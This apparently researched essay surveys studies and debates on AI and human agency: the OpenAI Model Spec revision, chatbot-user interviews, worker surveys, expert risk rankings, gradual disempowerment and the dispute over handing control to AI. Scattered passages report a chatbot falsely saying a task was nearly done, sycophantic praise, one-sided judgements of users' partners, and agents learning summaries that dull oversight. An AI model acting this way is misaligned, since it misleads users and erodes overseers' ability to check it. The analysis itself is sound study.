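
On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The new version's core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

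*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". These abilities closely match the beliefs, value judgements and actions in Sharma and colleagues' definition, but OpenAI's value concerns what people are able to do, whereas the study concerns what happens to them. A test of ability alone would miss the case of the woman in the forest example, because she could still write an accurate comment.

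The Spec is based on faithfulness to human intent. An earlier explanation, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, defends having models follow instructions on the grounds that the company values human autonomy. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. This approach protects users who change course or have unusual values. Its implications are less clear when someone asks an AI to write every message to a new partner. Faithfulness to that person's intent seems to favour writing the messages, while strengthening their ability to act for themselves could mean helping them find their own words.

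The new Spec also explains how models should use past conversations and memories to work out what people want. This could spare people from repeating themselves, but an assistant could also use what it remembers to resist when they change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Good examples would be especially useful for cases where a user's request conflicts with the user's agency.

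The Spec is evidence of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they may behave differently. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, notes that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. Researchers could check OpenAI's progress by running HumanAgencyBench and the change-of-mind tests on models trained before and after the revision.

### People and events outside the transcript

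Anthropic supplied the data for both studies of usage records and employed two of the disempowerment study's four authors. Outsiders cannot read the conversations to check the ratings, for good privacy reasons. Sharma and colleagues published their classification instructions, so other companies could apply the same method to their own records. They expect other companies' results to differ, because other assistants behave differently and attract different users.

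The disempowerment study also treats each conversation separately. Someone who asks for help with difficult messages every week for a year might be learning to write them or losing the confidence to try, and a single conversation could look the same in either case. Users' accounts of gaining agency can provide some of the missing information, but they cover far fewer people.

The study does not consider how conversations affect people other than the user. Claude sometimes called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of a quarrel, and some users ended relationships based on such judgements. The study counts this as a risk to the user, but the partner also lost a relationship and had no chance to give their side.

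## Interviews and surveys on how much control people have and want

Records of chatbot conversations rarely show what people did next or whether the help changed their lives, so researchers have to ask them. Between April and June 2025, Beacock and colleagues put these questions to 51 daily chatbot users living in New York (18), Singapore (19) and Berlin (14).

Participants first recorded short videos about three noteworthy experiences with AI. The researchers then interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours, often looking through recent chats together. In each country, four participants also gave an interview alongside a friend or relative, which let the researchers compare participants' accounts of their habits with what the other person had noticed. The researchers chose twelve people, because their earlier answers had been especially rich, to give a follow-up interview and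 comment on the early conclusions. People with a lot to say about AI therefore probably had extra influence on the findings.

### Five kinds of agency

Beacock and colleagues sorted the gains that participants reported into five kinds.

| Kind of agency | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete a particular task | An American fixed a door after ChatGPT recognised a part he could not name |
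| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | A participant in Germany used philosophical conversations to organise his thoughts |
| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | An American used a chatbot to calm down enough to judge a situation |
| Relational | Deal with other people | An American salesman used AI to compare personality profiles before an interview |
| Structural | Deal with complex systems and institutions | A parent in Singapore learned enough about autism services to judge clinicians' expertise |

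Gains in structural agency were less common than the other gains. The definition includes shaping institutions, but these gains mostly involved navigating them. The parent in Singapore, for example, could choose between clinicians more confidently but had no more say over which services existed.

Participants gave different explanations for their gains. A budget worker in Singapore said AI saved her enough time to take two-hour lunches with colleagues. A musician in New York said it reminded her of her good qualities and gave her the reassurance she needed. The time saved is easier to verify than whether the reassurance was justified, since a chatbot can praise people whether or not they deserve it.

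### Why errors did not put users off

One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including recognising spiritual abuse and leaving a religious cult.

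Older theories of trust in machines predict that people rely on a machine more when it performs well and less after it fails. Beacock and colleagues argue that their participants instead weighed the consequences of errors against how capable AI made them feel. A medical student said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," after his chatbot invented a figure while giving him investment advice.

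This can be a sensible way to use an unreliable tool, but people can only weigh the errors they notice. The business owner knew that she had no presentation. A German lawyer who used AI for translation said that its wrong results could be so believable that they were hard to tell from correct ones. Someone in the lawyer's position may underestimate the harm from errors and so overestimate how much AI is helping.

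The sample also makes it hard to say how most people respond to errors, because Beacock and colleagues deliberately recruited people who already used chatbots every day. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot and 60 give up after a serious mistake. A researcher who interviewed only the other 40 would find that mistakes do not put people off. The study is good evidence about why committed users stay, but not about how many others left.

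### Who reported the largest gains

People whose lives were unpredictable or who had little support reported the largest gains. One American woman had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She called her chatbot her "big sister" and said it had helped her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. A teacher in Singapore with many friends and interests used AI mainly for administration, lesson planning and proofreading, and reported much smaller gains.

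People in difficulty may have more to gain. A young man in Singapore reported no increase in agency because he already felt in control of his life. But people with little support have fewer friends or relatives who might notice bad advice. This may matter because, in Anthropic's usage records, users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement.

Self-confidence also affected how easily people rejected a chatbot's suggestions, even when they were free to do so. An American who doubted her own writing believed that whatever ChatGPT produced was much better. She kept revising emails with it, then blamed herself for wasting time. The salesman, who was more confident, found it much easier to reject suggestions and switched to another chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck.

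### Perceived and material gains

Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable may not bring new skills or better circumstances. A woman in Singapore believed that AI had improved her communication at work and so helped her earn more. She may be right, but interviews cannot show what she would have earned without AI.

Some gains could also reduce later ones. An American who used AI to analyse data caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". The experiments in which people gave up more easily after losing access to AI make this worry plausible, although those experiments lasted minutes rather than years. A stronger test would randomly offer some people a chatbot for a year and compare their skills, income and independence with those of people not offered one.

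Several of the researchers work for Google, which funded the study and makes Gemini, a competitor to ChatGPT. Google therefore has an interest in the conclusion that people value chatbots despite their errors. However, the researchers also stress that the benefits may be illusory, and 40 of the 51 participants mainly used ChatGPT.

### The Human Agency Scale

People usually choose whether to use a chatbot at home, but at work their employer often decides. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed US workers about tasks in their own jobs. Their Human Agency Scale describes how much human involvement a task needs when an AI agent helps with it. The table applies the scale's five levels to shortlisting ten of 200 job applicants.

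| Level | Definition | How the recruiter's shortlist might be made |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task alone | The AI reads the applications and chooses ten |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input to perform best | The recruiter settles one borderline case |
| H3 | Person and AI are equal partners and do better together than either alone | Each proposes ten names, and the recruiter compares the reasons before settling the list |
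| H4 | The AI needs human input to complete the task successfully | The AI cannot finish until the recruiter explains which experience matters |
| H5 | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | The recruiter works through every application, with the AI looking up facts as she goes |

Shao and colleagues do not consider higher levels better, because some tasks suit automation. The scale measures involvement rather than control. For example, at H2, one instruction from the recruiter might determine the whole shortlist. At H4, she might supply many facts about the job while the AI determines how much each one counts.

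### What workers said about their tasks

The final data cover 1,500 workers in 104 occupations and 844 tasks that people can do on a computer. Shao and colleagues collected the answers between January and May 2025, recruiting workers through LinkedIn and the online work platforms Prolific and Upwork. They kept only occupations with at least ten participants, with an average of about 14 per occupation. The workers were spread across sectors much like the US workforce, but people who find work online may be more comfortable with technology than others in the same jobs.

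In the survey, workers rated from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely") how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. These averages can hide disagreement, because a task would score 3 if half the workers answered 1 and half answered 5.

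When workers rated their desire to have a task automated at 3 or higher, 69% of the time they said that automation would free time for more valuable work. Whether they could use the time that way depends on their employers. Workers were somewhat less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or feared losing their jobs over. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average rating above 3. One participant wanted AI to make workflow less tedious but wanted "no content creation" from it.

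The survey measured desired involvement less directly, by asking how much collaboration with AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively", with answers matching H1 to H5. Shao and colleagues treat the answers as the levels workers wanted, but workers may want more or less involvement than they think a task needs. An accountant who wishes AI could handle expense claims alone, but thinks it would make mistakes, would give a high answer. An illustrator who thinks AI could draw a book cover alone, but still wants to draw it herself, would give a low one.

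Workers most often chose H3 in 47 of the 104 occupations. This could show a broad wish for partnership with AI, but the answer option described H3 as "moderate collaboration", and people who are unsure often choose the middle of a scale. Editors were the only occupation that most often chose H5.

### The gap between workers and AI experts

Shao and colleagues also recruited 52 AI experts to rate what level of human involvement was feasible for each task with current technology. At least two experts rated each task. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than experts for 47.5% and a lower one for the remaining 25.6%.

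Some of this disagreement is probably noise. If both groups had picked levels at random, with all five equally likely, they would have agreed on 20% of tasks. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). But workers gave the higher rating almost twice as often as experts did, so the difference is unlikely to be only noise.

The reason for the gap is less clear. Shao and colleagues suggest that workers want more human agency than the technology requires, which could cause friction as AI improves. But the question asked what workers thought a task needed, so workers and experts may instead have disagreed about facts. Workers may have underestimated AI, or experts may have underestimated the work. For example, an AI researcher may not know how often a travel agent's customers change their minds halfway through a booking.

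The experts considered H1 the most common level in 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. They considered H5 the most common only for mathematicians and aerospace engineers. These ratings describe the AI systems of early 2025 and are now out of date, most obviously for mathematicians.

Workers' wishes also seem to have had little influence on what companies were building. Shao and colleagues used an AI model to match the tasks with start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. The number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between tasks workers wanted to automate and tasks they wanted to keep, whether or not AI could already do them. This is only one investor's portfolio, and investors may care more about what employers will pay for than about what workers want.

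### How AI experts ranked the loss of human agency

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. One risk was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce people's control. Possible results include feeling disempowered, becoming less able to shape a fulfilling life and losing mental abilities.

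The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others said. In September 2025, the experts gave ratings and could explain them. In October and again in November, they saw the group's ratings and anonymous explanations, and could change their own ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest, though people may still move towards the majority. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

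For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely each level was by 2030. Suppose an expert gave 10 points to negligible harm, 20 to minor, 40 to substantial, 20 to severe and 10 to catastrophic. The expected severity would be 3.

Loss of human agency was not among the five risks rated most severe if organisations and governments continued as before. Those five were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their scores ranged from 3.49 to 3.44, so a risk could narrowly miss the top five. Loss of agency was also outside the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. In that ranking, 26.8% of experts chose weapons and cyberattacks, the top risk, and 21.6% chose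 the fifth.

Despite the lower ranking, the experts gave this risk, like the other 23, at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if organisations and governments took pragmatic precautions. The way the study measured severity may have lowered the ranking. In MIT FutureTech's guide to the ratings, catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. That scale is harder to apply to millions of people gradually making fewer decisions for themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find security disasters easier to imagine than gradual social change.

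Concern about agency may also have been spread across several categories. The study's definitions of false information and overreliance both mention damage to people's autonomy. An expert worried that a few companies would control everyone's choices could have chosen concentration of power instead. The ranking of one category probably understates the concern, but adding these categories together would overstate it, because each also covers other harms.

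### Whom the experts held responsible

For nearly all the risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations), with median ratings of 4 to 5 out of 5. People affected by AI decisions mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

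A minority placed more responsibility on users. One expert, discussing discrimination, compared AI to a knife and argued that making manufacturers responsible for every stabbing would only lead them to sell blunt knives. The comparison works best when a user deliberately causes harm, and less well when someone relies on a chatbot without knowing how its maker trained it.

The ratings combine who should act, who is able to act and whose conduct contributes to the harm. A high rating for AI developers could therefore reflect their skills, their duties or both. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a company that slows down for safety puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that do not. This is a reasonable case for enforceable rules, but the survey did not test which rules would work. Assigning most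 of the responsibility to companies and governments also does not give the people affected more say in what those institutions do.

Some participants nominated themselves, so the panel was not a random sample of experts. Most of the sample (79%) came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than other experts. This could raise all the ratings without greatly changing their order.

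### Asking people how much control they want

A survey of the public has to make "control" specific enough for people to answer. People have little reason to say no when asked whether they want more control over AI in their lives, because the question includes no drawback. They might answer differently if asked whether they would spend ten minutes a day approving an AI agent's actions. Control could also mean switching AI off, choosing what data it uses or appealing against its decisions, so two people who both ask for more control could want different laws.

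Researchers can instead infer how much people value control from their choices, as in the estimate of what flexible hours are worth to Uber drivers. But choices reveal preferences only among the available options, so that estimate cannot show how much drivers want a say over fares.

Shao and colleagues say that some participants could also have withheld honest answers because they feared losing their jobs or being monitored. Workers might worry that saying AI could do most of their work would give their employer a reason to replace them, so they might claim to want more involvement than they do. Anonymous surveys can reduce this fear, but only if people believe that their answers are anonymous.

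Lack of experience also makes people's wishes harder to interpret. Players in the chip-trading game, for example, chose between forms of help without knowing how well the AI bargained. Experience can also change the kind of control people want. A new user of an AI agent might ask to approve every action and later prefer a good way to interrupt the agent, as the habits of experienced Claude Code users suggest.

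Before people use an AI system, researchers could ask them what control they want, let them try several versions for a few months, and then ask again. They would also need to follow those who stopped using it.

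## Arguments that agency matters more as AI coordinates society

People can say how much control they want over their own work or chatbot, but they cannot see how their choices will combine with everyone else's. An AI system that coordinates people affects how those choices combine, so it could change what a whole industry does while each of the system's users remains satisfied.

Four arguments conclude that human agency matters more when AI systems coordinate society. Each succeeds only if coordination makes a loss of agency larger, or harder to reverse, than if the same software helped one person at a time.

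### One adviser for 1,000 organisations

The argument from shared influence has three premises:

1. When more than one option is defensible, an AI adviser's preference often settles the decision.
2. Many organisations consult the same AI system.
3. The system tends to favour the same option whoever asks.

It concludes that decisions which would have varied between organisations will mostly go one way, whether or not anyone intended this.

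Suppose 1,000 employers each decide whether to count work experience from before a career break. If they decide independently and are equally likely to choose either option, about 500 will count it, and the number will rarely fall outside 450 to 550 (the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16). Now suppose they all consult one AI system that favours ignoring the experience, and they follow it 86% of the time, as the analysts did in the coin-flip trial. About 860 will ignore the experience, so someone returning to work after raising children will find about 140 employers that count her early career, instead of about 500.

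This happens because the employers share an adviser. If each had its own adviser, and a separate coin toss decided which option each adviser favoured, the advice would influence every employer just as strongly, but the influences would mostly cancel out and about 500 employers would still count the experience. With one adviser and one coin toss, the number would be either about 140 or about 860. A researcher who studied only one employer could not tell these situations apart.

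The figure of 860 is an extrapolation from that one trial, in which the agent was told to argue for one side. Real employers may follow advice much less, as the university admissions officers did when researchers changed the scores they saw. But a weaker influence could still matter. If the adviser's preference moved each employer's choice by 10 percentage points instead of 72, about 550 employers would ignore the experience, more than would normally happen by chance.

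The main objection is that organisations have never decided independently. Employers read the same textbooks, hire the same consultants and copy their competitors. Perhaps 860 of them would have ignored the experience anyway. An AI system that agreed with them would then change little, but if it disagreed and settled 72% of decisions, as in the trial, only about 240 employers would still ignore the experience. The objection weakens the claim that AI would destroy variety, but not the claim that it would concentrate the power to change what most organisations do.

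Uniformity can also be useful, as in accounting rules. But companies can read those rules and object to them, while how an AI system weighs career breaks may not be written down anywhere.

Competition between AI companies might restore some variety if their systems favoured different options. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites research suggesting that differently built language models may develop similar internal representations, though later training can make them behave differently. It would be easy to test how much AI advisers differ by asking several of them the same questions, using ones that have defensible answers on both sides.

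### When refusing becomes costly

Advice leaves people formally free to choose otherwise. Systems that match, price or schedule people can make that freedom expensive to use:

1. People and organisations adapt their work to a system that coordinates them.
2. As more of them adapt, anyone who refuses has fewer alternatives.
3. People who cannot afford to refuse have to accept changes to the system's rules.

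The conclusion is that a right to leave protects people less as the system spreads, so they need some other influence over its rules.

Suppose a region has 100 agencies that employ carers for older people. If 20 of them use the same scheduling system, a carer who dislikes it can work for the other 80, but if 95 use it, she has only five to choose from. Each agency only wanted to save time on rotas and didn't mean to take away her alternatives. If the supplier then starts giving fewer shifts to carers who decline late visits, she will probably accept them, much as Uber's drivers accepted dynamic pricing because they saw no other option.

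Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call a system in this position a "coordination hub". They argue that some AI systems have become a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies. By their test, something is an actor if others must organise their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. It does not have to be conscious or a legal person. Society came to treat corporations as actors for similar practical reasons, without believing that they had minds.

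Organisations also find it hard to remove a system once they have redesigned their procedures around it. Staff become skilled at working with it, and suppliers build other products that depend on it. When the organisation wants something better, improving the existing system is easier than planning the work from scratch. At the care agencies, the staff who knew which carer got on with which client might have left.

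One objection is that refusing many valuable things puts a person at a disadvantage. This is true of telephones and bank accounts precisely because they help so many people deal with one another. The carer's problem, however, is having no say over rules that someone else can change overnight. People also have little choice about using a common language, but no supplier can suddenly change its grammar.

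Calling the system an actor may also distract from the people who control it. The supplier wrote the rule about late visits and the agencies bought the system, so a union or regulator can direct its demands to them. This objection concerns the label more than the argument, which works equally well if the supplier has the power.

One of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' own examples is a harder case for the argument. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government replaced it with teachers' assessments. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use the case to show how quickly an algorithm can lose legitimacy, but it also shows people bypassing a system that had determined results across the country.

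They could do so partly because an alternative was available and the harm was obvious. This was harder when a British welfare system wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest the result because frontline staff relied on the same outputs. The government paused only parts of the system. The carers are closer to the claimants' position, since each would lose a few shifts without others seeing it.

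### When people can no longer take over

Even people with the right to overrule a system may lose the ability to do so. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983):

1. People keep a skill by using it.
2. Automation takes over the routine work in which they would use it.
3. People remain responsible for the cases that automation cannot handle, which are often the hardest.

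Automation leaves people least prepared to take control when it matters most. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises Bainbridge's argument that automation also gives people the job of monitoring, which they are bad at sustaining.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude that when people supervise AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while checking a rapid stream of plans, tool calls and results. As they tire, they approve more with less scrutiny. If developers train an agent on those approvals as signs of success, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would reduce scrutiny further. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and have not shown that it is happening.

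The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths that could become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth of this kind, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after, or about six fewer patients in every 100.

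The doctors may have lost some of their skill, but the study does not establish this. It compared two periods, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between them, so the doctors may have been more rushed. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the earlier rate without it. Either AI did not fully make up for a loss of skill, or something else had changed, such as the mix of patients. Three months is too short to show whether a loss would last. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and then test all of them without it.

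Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that judging search results is different from authorising an agent's actions, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but not to conclude that they won't adapt.

A stronger objection is that organisations can prevent much of the loss of skill. Airlines make pilots practise in simulators for emergencies they may never meet. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar measures, including regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and deliberate errors in an agent's output to test whether its overseer notices them. If these measures work, employers can pay to prevent the loss, though those who compete on price may prefer not to. Mitchell and colleagues also admit that monitoring how well people oversee AI could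 become workplace surveillance.

Practice does not make up for missing staff when software fails, and coordination makes this problem worse. Suppose an ambulance service once had 40 dispatchers who could each handle ten calls an hour, and now has five who supervise software. If the software fails when 300 calls an hour are coming in, the five dispatchers can handle only 50 of them, however well trained they are. A service that covers one town could ask its neighbours for help, but if they use the same software, theirs may have failed too.

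### When institutions no longer need people

An ambulance service without dispatchers still wants to serve its callers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions could also lose some of their reasons for serving people:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
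2. AI could replace much of that work and cooperation.
3. Competition pushes companies and states to make the replacement, even if nobody wants the overall result.

They conclude that people could permanently lose influence over their institutions without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues' clearest example is the state, which depends on people in three ways. It taxes their earnings, so it has an interest in keeping them healthy, educated and productive. It needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. It also relies on officials and judges, who use discretion in applying its laws. AI could weaken all three kinds of dependence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

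Citizens could lose much of their leverage over a government while keeping all their legal rights. Suppose a government gets £80 of every £100 of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending. If strikes or emigration stop a tenth of this activity, the government loses £8. If taxes on AI companies replace most of that revenue and only £10 still comes from people, the same disruption costs it £1.

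People could live well on investments or state payments, and even grow richer, while having less and less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Because measures of income would not reveal it, they suggest tracking things like the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

They also doubt that one institution can easily correct another. A government could tax AI companies and share out the money. This would solve an economic problem but make a political one more serious, because citizens would depend on the government for their income while contributing less to its revenue.

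Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only feedback that worsens the danger. People form movements, governments change course, and conflict can redirect or stop a technology. On this view, a new technology creates possibilities, but people decide whether to pursue them. Recent history offers some support, since opposition to algorithmic management has already produced court rulings, a European directive and an international treaty.

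The objection is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, because they do consider whether people would notice the change and organise against it. They answer that companies made rich by AI could use the money to influence both governments and public opinion. Resistance may also depend on the leverage that people are losing. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the strikers. If Jedlička is right that people will resist, their success depends largely on whether they do so while employers and governments still need them.

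States also serve people for reasons other than needing them. Pensioners do little paid work, but many democracies treat them generously because they vote and because others think they deserve it. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and has remained a democracy, helped by institutions it built before the oil and gas were found. Neither example involves a state that needs hardly anyone's labour, taxes or military service, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear most. No such state has existed, so their argument gives a good reason to watch for early signs but little basis for estimating how likely the outcome is.

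### Getting what one asked for

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that building AI systems that do what people intend would not be enough to preserve human agency. A system can satisfy each request and still leave people with fewer choices later, so the paper argues that researchers should treat preserving agency as a separate goal.

A recruiter could lose agency even if her AI agent always follows her instructions. Each week, she asks it for the best shortlist and gets a good one. After three years, she can no longer judge applicants unaided, her employer has cancelled the advertisements that used to bring in unusual candidates, and applicants write only what the agent rewards. She did not ask for any of these changes.

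A system designed to protect a recruiter's future freedom would sometimes have to act against her wishes, for example by making her read applications on a day when she just wanted a list of candidates. Someone would have to decide how much present convenience she should give up for that freedom. If the AI company decided, it would be taking away one kind of agency to protect another. Employers and professional bodies have a better claim to set such requirements because the recruiter can argue with them. The AI agent could then follow instructions, including an agreed instruction to let her work without it once a month.

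### Coordination without control is not new

The opposing case starts from the observation that nobody has ever fully controlled a large economy or government. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let people coordinate without knowing one another's circumstances. A baker who sees the price of flour rise will use less of it, whether the cause is a drought or a new tax. Bureaucracies sort people into categories so that officials can deal with millions of them. Markets and bureaucracies both discard most information about a person, and both can treat people badly without anyone intending it.

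Some social scientists describe AI as a "social technology", a way of reorganising relations among people. A language model condenses an enormous body of human writing, much as a price condenses facts about supply and demand. On this view, the useful questions are what a model leaves out and who gains as a result. People have asked the same questions about older institutions for centuries.

In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting every load. Honest traders benefited, but the owners of grain warehouses learned to mix in just enough good grain to lift a poor load into a higher grade. Farmers thought the owners were cheating them and found it hard to organise against a system that seemed technical. Grading had reduced their control over what their grain was worth. They regained some of that control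 through politics when Illinois began regulating the warehouses in the 1870s, and the grades stayed in use.

Institutions also leave more decisions to people than their organizational charts show. Officials in different departments constantly adjust to one another, and many of their decisions involve goals with no common measure, such as helping unemployed people now or creating jobs for later. An AI system can calculate the effects of a policy, but no calculation settles how much each goal should count. This is a reason to expect people will still have important choices to make, although the coin-flip trial shows they may let an AI system make them.

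AI can also give people collective power that they lacked. Suppose 5,000 tenants have each paid £60 in unlawful charges. If a lawyer charges £100 to check each contract, checking them all costs £500,000 to recover £300,000, so nobody brings the claim. If AI can check each contract for £1, the total is £5,000. Uber drivers have already pooled their trip records to discover how the company divided fares, and AI mediators have helped small groups agree on statements. However, the landlord will have AI too, and may use it to contest all 5,000 claims. Cheap analysis helps weaker parties most where they previously could not afford any.

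The last opposing argument is that delegation can leave people freer. A father who lets software plan the week's meals, bus journeys and bills may have an extra evening with his children. He would lose something if the software planned badly, but he might sensibly not want to choose his own electricity supplier. Coordination can also give him options he could not arrange himself, such as a bus that changes its route when enough people need it.

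This case shows that people do not always lose agency when a system coordinates them. A fair comparison is between AI and the prices, forms and managers it replaces, some of which served people poorly. But the case does not remove the concern about shared advice. A market price reflects many buyers and sellers, none of whom can usually set it alone, whereas one company can change an AI system's preferences for all its users in an afternoon. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues make the related point that a market coordinates people but is not an actor, because its results come from many separate decisions. The Chicago farmers also recovered some control because they had votes and the city needed their grain. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people's labour may give them less leverage in future.

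### The dispute among AI company leaders

In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about how much control people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument resembles the one for self-driving cars. Supporters of handing over authority say that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing deaths, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

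Mills relied on unnamed sources for the views inside the company but also cited public remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

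Anthropic's rivals argued against handing society over to AI, though they did not name the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but that they did not always think it would be good. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, describe how a handover could happen because they want to prevent one.

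Amodei replied on the day the report appeared. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern but considers it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI carry out tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the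 reply did not address Amodei's earlier remarks.

The distinction between governing and carrying out tasks works well in extreme cases. Most people wouldn't consider it a loss of self-government when AI parks a car, but they would reject an AI parliament. The distinction is harder to apply to coordinating roles, because many small tasks can add up to something like a policy. If one company's software drove most of the cars in a city, its rules about which streets to use and who should give way would work much like traffic law, though no council had voted for them. Likewise, each of the 1,000 employers delegates only a task when it asks an AI system how to treat career breaks, but together the answers could work like a policy. To keep such systems under democratic control, governments would have to notice when a private tool had begun to work like a public rule.

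All these companies sell AI, so each has a commercial reason to present its own position as the one that protects people. Given Amodei's complaint about slogans, customers and regulators could fairly judge the companies by whether their products let people see which options the system has discarded, change its default preferences and switch to a competitor without losing their records.

### The European advisers' statement

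Two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, issued a joint statement on 16 November 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* warns that people, organisations and societies are becoming more dependent on AI, and argues that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". It recommends enforcing the AI Act and other existing laws without weakening them. Lower-risk uses could advance more quickly, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing, oversight and safeguards.

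Treating difficulty of reversal as a separate reason for caution fits the arguments that refusal becomes harder and people lose skills. A scheduling system may pose little danger when an agency installs it, yet be very hard to remove five years later. Regulators who considered only the immediate risk would approve it. If they also considered reversibility, they could ask the agency to show, before it dismisses its planners, how it would manage without the system for a week.

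The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them, and to learn from failures and near misses. Independent evaluators could test for shared influence by asking widely used systems the same questions and publishing which options they tend to recommend. Employers would then know that the AI advice they received about career breaks leaned a particular way, and that their competitors were getting advice that leaned the same way.

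The statement lists human agency among the things regulation should safeguard. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an American non-profit, points out that such a promise can leave unclear whether it covers a system's operator, its overseer or the person whose case the system decides.
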